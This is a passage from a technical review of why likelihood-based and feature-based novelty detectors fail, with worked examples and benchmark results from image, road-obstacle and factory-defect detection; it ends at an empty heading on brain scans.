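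Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues provide more evidence for this explanation in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks* (2020). They separated images into waves and combined the strengths of the waves in one image with the positions of the waves in another. The mixed image looks mostly like the one that supplied the positions, but its likelihood correlated above 0.8 with that of the image that supplied the strengths and below 0.05 with that of the image it resembled. They also replaced Glow's convolutional layers, which work on small neighbourhoods, with fully connected ones. The new model predicted clothing images worse, at 4.8 bits per dimension instead of 2.9, but detected digits better, with an AUROC of 0.81 instead of 0.15.

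Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, gave an explanation that doesn't depend on the architecture. If images come from a source Q, their average log-likelihood under a model P is

E_Q[log p(x)] = −KL(Q‖P) − H(Q)

The entropy H(Q) is the shortest average code length any model could achieve for images from Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), is the extra average length from using a model P that doesn't match Q. Suppose photographs have an entropy of 10,000 bits and the model fits them perfectly, while house numbers have an entropy of 6,000 bits and the mismatch adds 2,000. The house numbers then average 8,000 bits, so they score as more normal than the photographs.

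If entropy explains the failure, the failure should occur only when the novel images are simpler than the familiar ones, which fits the one-way effect. Raising the entropy of the novel images should also remove the failure. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) tested this by adding faint random noise to house-number images. Once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01, Glow's AUROC was close to 1, even though the images still showed house numbers. The noise probably increased the mismatch as well, because ordinary photographs contain little of it, so the test doesn't show the effect of entropy alone.

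A model trained on photographs never generates house numbers, even though it gives them a high density. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains this by intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which images of a certain kind can vary. Simple images have a low intrinsic dimension, so they occupy a very small volume. The probability of generating an image from a region is roughly the region's density times its volume, so a region with a high density but a tiny volume can still have almost no probability.

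A simplified version of their example has three dimensions. A model puts 99.9% of its probability on a flat sheet 1 unit long, 1 unit wide and 0.0001 thick. The other 0.1% lies along a thread 1 unit long and 0.0001 thick in both other directions. The density is 0.999 / 0.0001, or about 10,000, in the sheet and 0.001 / 0.0001², or 100,000, in the thread. The model gives points on the thread ten times the density of points on the sheet, but only one generated point in a thousand falls on the thread.

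With real images the volumes are far smaller. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) calculates that a set of smooth images containing all the MNIST digits fills only 10⁻¹¹⁶ of the space of possible images. If a model gave this set a probability of one in a billion, its average density there would be 10¹⁰⁷ times that of a model that gives every possible image the same density. If Kamkari and colleagues' explanation is right, likelihood and intrinsic dimension together should separate images that likelihood alone does not.

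These explanations are mostly compatible because they cover different parts of the problem. The entropy equation gives the conditions under which simple images will have a higher average likelihood. Intrinsic dimension explains how a model can give them that likelihood without generating them. Local correlations explain why training raises the density of house numbers in particular. Kamkari and colleagues describe their work as complementary to the explanation based on local correlations.

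Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem disagree with Kamkari and colleagues about how well the model fits. If no image could belong to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give every SVHN image a density of zero, and the failure could not occur. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept this and conclude that imperfect fit may be part of the cause. Kamkari and colleagues find it very plausible that the two sets don't overlap, but they think the model can fit well almost everywhere and be wrong only in a region of tiny volume.

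A better training score would not guarantee that a model assigns low likelihood to outliers. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density and any finite list of outliers, another density has the same value at every training image and is as high as you like at the outliers. The proof keeps the original density in tiny balls around the training images, small enough to hold at most half the probability, and moves the remaining probability to the outliers. Both densities have the same likelihood on the training data, so which one the model learns depends on the architecture and the training procedure. Le Lan and Dinh also prove that even a perfect density model is not enough to determine which inputs are anomalous.

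### The bias in newer models

Much of this evidence dates from 2018 to 2021 and concerns Glow, PixelCNN++ and variational autoencoders. Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step, have since become common and have the same problem. Kamkari and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10, and its likelihood detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.064, almost the same as their flow's 0.063. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow*, a 2026 paper, confirms the effect in a newer relative of diffusion models.

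In the most extensive recent comparison, *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by density under several kinds of model, so blank images and noise could not influence the result. The simplest images still had the highest density. The rank correlation between density and simplicity, measured by JPEG file size, was 0.90 for PixelCNN++ and 0.76 for a diffusion model. DINOv2's ranking was almost unrelated to most of the others. Lu, Hao and Chen attribute this to the low resolution of CIFAR-10, since DINOv2 learned from much larger images.

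They also trained models on a single photograph, the one the fully trained models had given the lowest density. Glow's ranking of the test images after this training still correlated at 0.84 to 0.89 with its ranking after training on the whole set. For iGPT, an autoregressive model, the correlation was at least 0.94. Schirrmeister and colleagues had similarly found in 2020 that Glow models trained on four different image collections ranked images almost identically, with correlations above 0.96. This is a serious problem for a novelty detector, because its score should depend on the training data, yet the ranking stays much the same when that data changes.

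A possible cause is the order in which models learn. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports that diffusion models are biased towards simple statistics during training, and analyses how much data they need to learn correlations between pairs of values and among larger groups. Smoothness depends mostly on pairs of neighbouring pixels, while an object's shape involves many pixels at once. The study did not test novelty detection, so the connection is only suggestive.

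The bias may also affect data other than images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025) applied a diffusion model to proteins with small molecules bound to them. Protein complexes from unfamiliar families generally had lower likelihoods, as expected. The likelihoods for one family, the α-carbonic anhydrases, clearly deviated from what its biology suggested, and the paper attributes this to the same preference for simple inputs.

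### Correcting the score

Raising an alarm when the likelihood is unusually high, as well as when it is unusually low, only partly solves the problem. Serrà and colleagues tried this with Glow, using the distance from the average log-likelihood as the score. The AUROC rose to 0.845 for house numbers and 0.963 for blank images, but was only 0.458 for celebrity faces. The method also fails when two unusual features cancel out. If a smooth background shortens the code by 1,536 bits and an unfamiliar object lengthens it by about as much, the total length is average and the detector raises no alarm.

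Serrà and colleagues' main proposal subtracts the complexity of the image from its code length. With D for the number of dimensions and L(x) for the compressed size in bits per dimension, the score is

S(x) = −(1/D) log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A high score is a sign of novelty. It means that a general-purpose compressor gave the image a short code compared with the trained model's. A blank image has a short code under the model but an even shorter one under the compressor, so its score is high. With Glow and the FLIF compression format, the AUROC rose from 0.083 to 0.950 for house numbers and from 0.024 to 1.000 for blank images.

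In the worked example, the compressor also saves bits on the smooth background. Ideally, its saving cancels the model's and leaves the 20 bits for the rare object. But the two savings must match very closely. If they differ by 2%, about 31 bits of the background saving remain, which is more than the object contributes.

Schirrmeister and colleagues criticize Serrà and colleagues for using training images as the familiar cases in their evaluation. When Schirrmeister and colleagues repeated the test with a PNG compressor and separate test images, the adjusted Glow score reached an AUROC of 0.754 for detecting house numbers. They also reversed the task, treating house numbers as familiar and CIFAR-10 images as novel. Plain likelihood worked well there, with an AUROC of 0.983, and the correction reduced it to 0.744.

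Another correction compares two generative models. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat each input as a background plus a meaningful part. They train one model on the original data and a second on copies in which random changes, typically to 10–20% of the values, have destroyed much of the meaning. The score is

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p_background(x)

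and a low value suggests novelty. If both models predict the background equally well, it cancels, and only the meaningful part affects the score. For a PixelCNN++ model trained on clothing, the AUROC for digits rose from 0.089 to 0.994. With CIFAR-10 and house numbers it rose from 0.095 to about 0.93.

The improvement was smaller on a task closer to practical use. Ren and colleagues trained a model on DNA fragments from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and tested it on 60 classes discovered after 2016. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of the DNA letters G and C, which varies widely between bacteria. The ratio removed most of this dependence, but the AUROC rose only from 0.626 to 0.755. At a true positive rate of 80%, the false positive rate was still 47%. New classes genetically close to the known ones were harder to detect.

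Schirrmeister and colleagues used a more general background model, trained on 80 million small images of all kinds. With two Glow models, the AUROC for house numbers was 0.939. They also proposed a method that needs no second model. Glow processes an image in three stages and produces part of its output at each. The early stages mainly capture local detail, and the last captures overall shape. When they swapped these parts between two images, the part from the last stage determined what the new image showed. Scoring only the last stage raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.088 to 0.929.

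Kamkari and colleagues use two thresholds. Their detector raises an alarm if the likelihood is low, or if the likelihood is high but the estimated intrinsic dimension is low. For a flow, they estimate this dimension by counting the independent directions in which a small change to the noise has a noticeable effect on the image. They compared several corrections on the same trained flows, with these AUROCs:

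| Familiar images | Novel images | Likelihood | Complexity-adjusted | Likelihood ratio | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.063 | 0.835 | 0.299 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | 0.391 | 0.479 | 0.396 | 0.655 |
| Clothing | Digits | 0.073 | 0.939 | 0.666 | 0.951 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.771 | 0.302 | 0.987 |
| House numbers | Celebrity faces | 0.996 | 0.639 | 0.099 | 0.996 |

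The complexity adjustment and the likelihood ratio improve detection in the well-known failure cases but worsen it where plain likelihood already worked. An engineer who doesn't know what novelty to expect can't tell which case applies. The ratio also did much worse with these flows than in Ren and colleagues' tests with PixelCNN++. The two-threshold method avoids this harm, but its reported figures somewhat overstate its performance because they use the best possible pair of thresholds for each false alarm rate. Engineers could not choose those thresholds without examples of the novel images.

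### Removing the bias does not supply meaning

Adjusting the score for complexity makes house numbers and blank images easy to separate from CIFAR-10, because their simplicity had hidden them. CIFAR-100 is a harder test because its photographs show other kinds of object but have the same size and style as those in CIFAR-10, and about the same complexity. Serrà and colleagues' adjusted PixelCNN++ score had an AUROC of only 0.535 on this test, compared with 0.526 for plain likelihood. The adjusted score gave 0.514 for unseen images from CIFAR-10 itself, which are not novel, so new kinds of object scored as hardly more novel than new pictures of familiar kinds.

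Glow's adjusted score did better on CIFAR-100, at 0.736. But it also gave 0.618 for unseen CIFAR-10 images, so part of the apparent success came from telling training images from new ones. Schirrmeister and colleagues repeated the test without this problem and got an AUROC of 0.573. Some classes in the two collections overlap, as Serrà and colleagues note, so we shouldn't expect any detector to separate them perfectly. Still, a score this close to chance would be of little use to a car that has to notice an unfamiliar object on an ordinary street.

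The other corrections that Schirrmeister and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100 were only a little better, with an AUROC of 0.600 for Glow's last stage and 0.668 for the ratio to the general image model. The AUROC rose much more, to about 0.85, when they also trained the CIFAR-10 model to give low likelihoods to images from the general collection. With this training, the model learns which differences matter from examples that the engineers chose. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) makes the related criticism that the corrections reduce everything the model has learned to one or a few numbers.

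Kim and Yoon get information about what an image shows from a separate network, trained on a large general image collection. The network compares each new image with the stored training images, and the program adds more noise the less similar the image is to its closest match. The flow then calculates the likelihood of the noisy image. On ten pairs of image collections, the likelihoods came out in the expected order. The method worked about as well when Kim and Yoon gave the flow only the noise. The flow's likelihood served only to measure how much noise the program had added, and all the information about what the image showed came from the other network.

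## Would a perfect model or learned features remove the problem?

Even a perfect density model would leave the problem in place, so the imperfect models used so far don't fully explain the failures. Nearly all the detectors also worked on raw pixels. Measuring distance in features learned by a neural network instead helps a great deal with some kinds of novelty, but a score that adds up many features can still miss one critical change.

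### A perfect density model

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, assume unlimited data and a model that gives exactly the right density everywhere, so any remaining failure can't come from poor training or a bad fit.

An image or a sensor reading is one way of recording an event, and software can convert it to another format. The argument starts from the principle that if the conversion is continuous and reversible, the event's status as normal or anomalous should not change, because no information is lost and the event is still the same. Classification meets this requirement in ideal conditions, since a classifier with unlimited data can learn the same categories from either format.

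Density does not meet it. If f is the conversion, the density of the converted data is

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

The determinant is the same stretching factor that appears in a normalizing flow's likelihood. Density falls where f spreads points out and rises where f pushes them together.

Suppose a car records its distance x to the vehicle ahead. The distance is always between 2 and 100 metres, and its probability density is proportional to 1/x, so short gaps are more common. One detector receives x. Another receives 1/x, which a stereo camera measures, up to a constant factor, as the shift between its two images. A third receives the logarithm of x. Each detector has a perfect density model for its own input.

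| Input to the detector | Density at 2 m | Density at 100 m | Reading that looks more anomalous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, x | 0.128 | 0.0026 | 100 m |
| Logarithm, ln x | 0.256 | 0.256 | Neither |
| Inverse distance, 1/x | 0.51 | 25.6 | 2 m |

A 2-metre gap is the most normal reading in one format and the most anomalous in another, even though software could calculate either format exactly from the other. Driving 2 metres behind another car is equally dangerous in all three formats, so density alone can't measure the danger.

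The logarithm in this example makes every reading equally dense. Le Lan and Dinh show that such a conversion exists for any distribution with a positive density on a convex region. For a single variable, it replaces each value with its percentile. For several variables, it takes them in order and replaces each value with its percentile among cases that have the same values for the earlier variables. The converted data have a density of 1 everywhere in a unit cube, so a density threshold can't separate any of these points from the others. Neither can a detector that flags unusually high likelihoods as well as low ones.

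Their next construction can produce any ranking. Choose a continuous score s(x) that always stays above some positive number. The conversion leaves every coordinate but the last unchanged and replaces the last one with

z_D = ∫₀^(x_D) [p(x₁, …, x_(D−1), t) / s(x₁, …, x_(D−1), t)] dt

This stretches the space by a factor of p/s, so the new density is p divided by p/s, which is s. Someone could make a perfect density model rank the inputs in any order they liked by recoding a single coordinate.

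Forcing the data into a standard shape such as a bell curve, as many learned representations do, doesn't help. For data with at least two dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct a conversion that swaps the densities of a chosen normal point and a chosen anomaly without changing the overall distribution.

### Real representations are not arbitrary

Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that engineers don't normally give a detector coordinates designed to mislead it. Their proofs show that misleading representations exist, but not that pixels or learned features are among them. One could also reject the principle and treat the data's format as useful knowledge, since people often choose a format because differences in it matter to them.

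Still, ordinary formats contain many choices made for reasons other than detecting anomalies, such as how manufacturers tune camera sensors and how the makers of datasets shrink images. Le Lan and Dinh also give an example that uses plain red, green and blue values. They generated an image of 15,625 pixels, nearly all close to black and about one in a thousand white. The white pixels are the obvious anomalies to a viewer, but they have the same density as the black ones, because the black pixels are spread over a range of colours a thousand times larger. Only a few pixels have a lower density, and they are a dark grey that is hard to tell from black.

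The proofs also assume that every possible input has a density above zero. If familiar and novel data never overlap, as some researchers assume for CIFAR-10 and house numbers, no reversible conversion can raise the novel data's density above zero. Kamkari and colleagues consider the detection task ill-posed unless the two are separate. Le Lan and Dinh argue that even the slightest random noise in the images makes them overlap. For a car, overlap seems more realistic, because a mattress in the lane is rare but not impossible.

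Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, defend density by stating when it works. By a standard theorem in statistics, the best possible score is the ratio

r(x) = p_novel(x) / p(x)

Ranking inputs by low density is optimal if novel inputs are spread evenly over the representation, because the numerator is then constant. Järve and colleagues therefore call density-based detection "inherently space-dependent".

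The condition shows that part of Le Lan and Dinh's argument still holds when nobody is trying to mislead the detector. Half of the novel cases lie beyond 51 metres if they are spread evenly over distance, but within 4 metres if they are spread evenly over inverse distance. An engineer who gives a density detector one of these inputs is therefore assuming where the unusual cases are and choosing what counts as unusual. Collecting more data or fitting the density better doesn't change that choice.

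Le Lan and Dinh recommend explicitly using a ratio of two densities as the score. Converting the data to another format divides both densities by the same determinant, which cancels, so the score stays the same. The likelihood ratios described earlier work this way. To use such a ratio, engineers have to specify how they expect anomalies to be distributed.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism of generative models. They estimate how probable an input is under the training distribution, not how probable it is that the input came from somewhere else. In the paper's simplest example, familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and novel values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar values flags anything far from 0 in either direction, including large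 negative values that are almost certainly familiar, and its AUROC is 0.855. As the model's centre is moved towards minus infinity, its fit gets steadily worse, but the detector ends up flagging the largest values and its AUROC rises to 0.921, the best any score can achieve here.

They also imagine a collection of pets, half dogs and half cats, with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If the breeds within each species are equally common, a model that has learned the frequency of every breed assigns any dog a probability 100 times lower than any cat. This difference doesn't help a user who wants to detect other kinds of animal. The model should treat all dogs as one group for that purpose, but which details to merge depends on what the user wants to find.

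### Distance in learned features

An image's features are the outputs of a late layer in a neural network, often several hundred or a few thousand numbers. Training a classifier shapes these numbers to separate the classes, so they should depend less than pixels do on how smooth the background is.

Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the features of a CIFAR-10 classifier. It detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.933, compared with 0.064 for the earlier diffusion model trained on pixels. It scored 0.865 on CIFAR-100, where plain pixel likelihood had been close to chance. The preference for easily compressed images therefore seems to come largely from training on pixels.

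A simpler and very common score is the Mahalanobis distance. From the training images, the program calculates the average features μ_k of each class k and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary within classes. The score of a new image with features z is

M(z) = min over k of (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

Strictly speaking, this is the squared distance to the nearest class. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, rewrite it as a sum over uncorrelated directions:

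M(z) = a₁²/λ₁ + a₂²/λ₂ + … + a_d²/λ_d

Here a_i is the distance from the class average along direction i, and λ_i is the variance in that direction. Each term is that distance in standard deviations, squared, so a shift of 0.1 in a direction that hardly varies can count for more than a shift of 10 in one that varies widely. This improves on pixel error, which gives the most weight to the largest changes.

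Janiak and colleagues nevertheless find that Mahalanobis detectors are "not universally reliable". Their performance depends strongly on the network that supplies the features, the data it was trained on and any later fine-tuning. Part of this variation comes from the length of the feature vectors. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that these lengths vary within and between classes in ways that don't fit the bell curves used to calculate the score, and rescales the vectors to correct this. Janiak and colleagues find that the best amount of rescaling differs between networks.

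In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of network made more difference than the choice of score. With ImageNet photographs as the familiar data and four other collections as novel, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.960 on features from one vision transformer and 0.850 on features from DeiT, which has the same architecture but different training. They also trained diffusion models on features from networks that had learned without labels. The average AUROC was 0.932 with DINOv2 but only 0.638 with MAE, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of images.

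In another of their tests, the familiar images showed healthy tissue and the novel ones contained tumours. The AUROC was 0.894 with a network trained on tissue images and 0.613 with one trained on ordinary photographs. Both networks received the same test images, but the features learned from photographs were much less useful for finding tumours.

Ding and colleagues also found that a better density fit improved detection with DINOv2's features. Li and colleagues found the opposite with a different network and a simpler model. They started with the bell curves behind the Mahalanobis distance and gradually replaced Σ with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. The fit became worse, but detection improved at every step. So the density model with the best fit isn't necessarily the best detector, even in learned features.

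### Features the classifier never learned

Training doesn't push a classifier to learn differences that don't help separate its own classes. Li and colleagues trained one to classify photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance. The network had learned what distinguishes cats from vehicles, and dogs share most of those traits, so the features of dogs and cats overlapped almost entirely.

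Li and colleagues then measured the problem in four larger networks trained on ImageNet. For each network and each novel collection, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to tell familiar images from novel ones using the network's features. They tested it on other images from the same sources. A real detector never has these novel examples, so the oracle's accuracy estimates the best that any detector could do with those features. On the hardest collection, which consists of object classes absent from ImageNet's usual 1,000, even the oracle couldn't clearly separate the two groups. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, although a non-linear classifier might remove some of it.

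The Mahalanobis distance did worse than the oracle, partly because it included features irrelevant to the task. To measure their effect, Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the familiar and novel features together and kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the best result. This raised the AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all the gap to the oracle.

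But the useful directions differed for each kind of novelty. In one vision transformer, the 32 directions that helped most with new object classes made the detector worse at finding textures and photographs of plants and animals. An engineer who doesn't know what kind of novelty will come next can't choose the right directions.

Some methods try to reduce the influence of irrelevant features using only familiar data. The relative Mahalanobis distance, for example, subtracts the distance to a single bell curve fitted to all the training images. Li and colleagues found that it helped vision transformers little or not at all when the novel images were new object classes. Janiak and colleagues found an improvement in most of their settings, especially for networks that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet, so the benefit appears to depend on the network.

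Larger networks learn more features, but detection improves slowly. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below a perfect score on the hardest collection. The best practical detector did worse, and choosing the right directions would again have recovered much of the difference.

### One critical feature among a thousand

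Suppose a network has learned the critical feature, and the detector uses 1,000 independent features, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on familiar inputs. The squared distance is the sum of the squared features. Each square has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so on familiar inputs the sum has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of √2,000, or about 45.

Now the critical feature moves by five standard deviations, which would be extreme on its own. This adds 5², or 25, to the average score. That is only about half of the score's standard deviation, so the change is hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation of the other 999 features. With the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate on familiar inputs, the detector raises an alarm in only 14% of these cases.

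Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023), in *No Free Lunch*, prove the general result. If one of d features shifts by Δ, then for large d

recall − false alarm rate ≈ Δ² × e^(−y²/2) / √(4πd)

where y is the height of the threshold above the mean, in standard deviations of the sum. With four times as many features, the detector's advantage over random alarms is only half as large. Hoshen (2023), in *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection*, illustrates the dilemma with a detector trained on pictures of ordinary birds that has to notice one with a very long beak. Beak length alone would be the ideal representation, but the engineers don't know that beforehand. If they include many other attributes to be safe, random variation in those attributes hides the beak.

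Reiss and colleagues also compared two anomaly scores based on the same features, one measuring distance to the nearest training images and the other from a linear classifier trained with labelled anomalies. With features from DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, the distance score had an AUROC of 0.600 for unusual facial expressions, while the classifier reached 0.892. For beard style, the figures were 0.606 and 0.942. The features contained most of the necessary information, but the distance score gave it too little weight.

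A detector can also test each feature separately, instead of adding them up, and raise an alarm if any is extreme. As with the largest patch error, this causes more false alarms. A limit of three standard deviations is reasonable for a single feature, but here it would raise an alarm on 93% of familiar inputs. Reducing that to 5% requires a limit of about 4.05 standard deviations. The next table compares the two detectors at a 5% false alarm rate.

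| Input | Alarms from the summed score | Alarms from per-feature tests |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5% | 5% |
| One feature moves by five standard deviations | 14% | 84% |
| 100 features move by one standard deviation each | 69% | 15% |

Per-feature tests are much better at finding a large change in one feature, and the summed score is better at finding small changes in many. Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011) study the same choice for regression problems in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*. They prove that, under some conditions, summed tests are close to optimal when at least about √p of p effects are present, and separate tests are optimal when no more than about the fourth root of p are. For p = 1,000 these limits would be about 32 and 6, although the results strictly apply only when p is very large. Between the limits, both methods can fail. Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan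 propose a method based on higher criticism, which John Tukey introduced in 1976. Higher criticism compares the number of moderately extreme results with the number expected by chance. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* shows that it works without advance knowledge of how many features have changed or by how much.

The extra sensitivity also causes more false alarms on harmless unfamiliar inputs, which the table's false alarm rate leaves out because it counts only familiar ones. When a harmless feature moves by five standard deviations, the per-feature alarm goes off 84% of the time, compared with 14% for the summed score. If all 1,000 features are equally likely to make such a jump and only one matters for safety, 999 of every 1,000 jumps are harmless. Real features can also have extreme values more often than a bell curve predicts, and then the limit has to be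 higher than 4.05.

If the engineers know which feature is critical, they can test it alone. A limit of 1.96 standard deviations on that feature keeps the false alarm rate at 5% and catches 99.9% of the five-standard-deviation shifts, and jumps in the other features don't affect the test. But the wrong guidance can make detection worse. Reiss and colleagues trained a network to classify pictures of cars by model, and a distance score on its features detected new car models with an AUROC of 0.968. When they trained it to classify the cars' orientation instead, the AUROC dropped to 0.671.

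## Small critical changes missed on roads, in factories and in medical scans

In most of the tests described so far, a detector had to tell one collection of images from another, such as photographs of animals from photographs of house numbers. But a dangerous change usually affects only part of an otherwise ordinary image. Researchers have tested detectors on such changes in road scenes, factory products and brain scans. In each field, the detectors find many large, distinct anomalies but miss subtler ones.

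A change can be inconspicuous because it is small and covers few pixels, or because it has low contrast and its pixels differ little from the ones they replace. A part can also be missing, leaving ordinary background where it should be, or misplaced, so that it looks normal but has the wrong position or shape. Reconstruction error is a poor measure of small changes because it is averaged over the whole image, and of low-contrast changes because squaring gives small differences little weight. Missing and misplaced parts can go undetected because every patch of the image may look familiar.

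### Obstacles on the road

*AD4AD* (Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues, 2026) compared eight detectors on AnoVox, a set of 1,850 frames from a driving simulator. The set covers ten road scenes, and 14.8% of the frames contain an object placed where it could endanger road users. All eight detectors are feature-based. They learn only from normal frames and score the features at each location, which gives a map of scores across the frame as well as a single score for it. Dinomaly and RD4AD reconstruct features instead of pixels.

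The maps are judged by pixel-level average precision, which summarises, over all thresholds, the share of flagged pixels that belong to an anomalous object. A map gets 1 if it scores all of the object's pixels higher than any other pixel. The next table shows five of the detectors, all using features from a small vision transformer. The AUROC treats frames with an anomalous object as the positive cases. The last column measures how well the map overlaps each object, with large and small objects counting equally.

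| Detector | AUROC for whole frames | Pixel-level average precision | Overlap per object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinomaly | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| FastFlow | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| PaDiM | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| CFA | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.85 |

Dinomaly has the best overall results, but Genilotti and colleagues found, on inspecting individual frames, that its maps tended to miss distant or tiny objects and could also be wrong where the road curved. They suggest that the patches used to compute the features are too coarse for small objects. The finding is qualitative, with no breakdown by object size, so the rate of such misses is unknown.

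An AUROC of 1.00 also leaves room for some missed frames. The figure is rounded, so about 1% of the frames with objects could score no higher than ordinary frames. Dinomaly's F1 score for whole frames (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) is 0.94 at the threshold that works best on the test frames. At that score, there are about 13 false alarms and missed frames in total for every 100 frames with objects that it catches.

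PatchCore stores features of patches from normal frames and scores each new patch by its distance to the nearest stored one. With all four feature networks in the benchmark, it separated frames with an object from frames without one almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99), but its anomaly maps mostly highlighted the wrong places (pixel-level average precision 0.02 to 0.09).

One possible explanation is that the highest score falls on the object and the rest of the map is noisy. The object would then be triggering the alarm, even if the map is of little use to a driver. Another is that frames with objects also differ from the normal ones in some other way, such as the scenery, and this difference triggers the alarm. The detector could then miss the same object on a familiar street. The published scores aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, but researchers could use a simulator to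 render each frame again without the object and check whether the alarm stops.

Genilotti and colleagues blame the poor maps on PatchCore's memory, which doesn't record where in the frame a patch came from. PaDiM models each location separately and had an average precision of 0.28 to 0.46, which supports their explanation. But CFA also stores patches from normal frames and reached 0.68 with one of the networks, so storing patches doesn't by itself cause the problem.

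Tests on real roads suggest that detectors can pick out small obstacles if the search is limited to the right area. In *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026) ran a feature-based detector on LostAndFound, a collection of 1,203 test frames with small obstacles on the road. Under the standard evaluation, which counts only pixels on the road and pavement, the average precision was 87%, and a threshold that caught 95% of the obstacle pixels flagged under 2% of the other pixels. When they counted the whole frame, the average precision fell to 0.2%, and catching 95% of the obstacle pixels meant flagging 70% of the rest. The false alarms came from areas the standard evaluation leaves out, such as buildings, vegetation and sky.

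The obstacles had the same scores in both evaluations. The score doesn't reflect that an unfamiliar patch matters more on the road than on a wall. The road mask added that information, which is why the results differed.

de Martino and colleagues also tested two versions of the detector on 1,800 railway frames with artificial obstacles, at three resolutions. Lowering the resolution makes the same obstacle cover fewer of the network's patches. With DINOv3, which uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the average precision fell from 57% at a width of 1,792 pixels to 25% at 896 and 11% at 640. With DINOv2, whose patches are 14 by 14 pixels, it was 44%, 47% and 40%.

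The study attributes DINOv3's steeper fall to its larger patches, but that can't be the whole reason. DINOv2 scored much higher at 640 pixels, with 45 patches across the width of the frame, than DINOv3 did at 896 pixels, with 56. The smallest object a detector can find seems to depend on what the network has learned as well as on the number of patches. Neither this study nor AD4AD included a driving policy, so they don't show which misses would have led to a collision.

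### Defects in factory products

Factory inspection provides the clearest evidence that the size of a change does not alone determine whether a detector finds it. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for MVTec AD 2, a benchmark with eight kinds of product. Like PatchCore, the detector compares image patches with a memory of normal ones, but it takes its features from DINOv3. It sets its threshold using only normal images.

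On the public test images, its pixel-level F1 score averaged 62.6%, ranging from 93.7% for fabric to 0.0% for drinks cans, whose defects people can barely see. On a second test set with hidden labels, the average was 57.4%, compared with 3.7% for PatchCore, which had done well on whole road frames. The score for wall plugs fell from 79% on the public images to 26% on the second set. Roming and colleagues attribute this drop mainly to subtler defects.

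Looking at example images, they found that the detector often missed

- broken-off pieces of wall plugs and an empty vial;
- very thin scratches on cans and sheet metal;
- a single hair in fruit jelly.

The detector can miss a change as large as an empty vial, yet it located very small defects in walnuts and rice, such as a speck on a grain. These observations are qualitative, with no counts for each type of defect, but they rule out size as the only cause of the misses.

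The hair and the scratches may be hard to detect because they are long and thin. SuperADD shrinks each image to 62.5% of its width and height and compares patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so each score covers a square about 26 pixels wide in the original. A hair 3 pixels wide that crosses the square fills about 12% of it. A hair 260 pixels long would cross about ten squares, and none of them would look very unusual. The same area in one compact spot would be about 28 pixels wide, enough to fill a square. Low contrast probably adds to the difficulty. In one example the detector did respond to a scratch on sheet metal, but only part of the scratch passed the threshold.

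Another reason this design has trouble with missing parts is that it gives a low score to any patch that resembles one in its memory. Where a piece has broken off, the image shows background, which normal images also contain. Roming and colleagues also divide each image into overlapping windows and process them separately, partly to prevent false alarms in empty areas between loose items such as wall plugs. But a detector that processes only part of the image has less information about what should fill an empty area. The windows improved the results for most products. They didn't help with vials, which fits this explanation, but they didn't help with fabric either.

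The benchmark also includes a harmless change, in lighting, which lowered the average F1 score only from 57.4% to 54.4%. The detector therefore isn't simply responding to any change in the raw pixels, although its F1 score for cans fell from 11.6% to 0.4%.

### Bright lesions in brain scans

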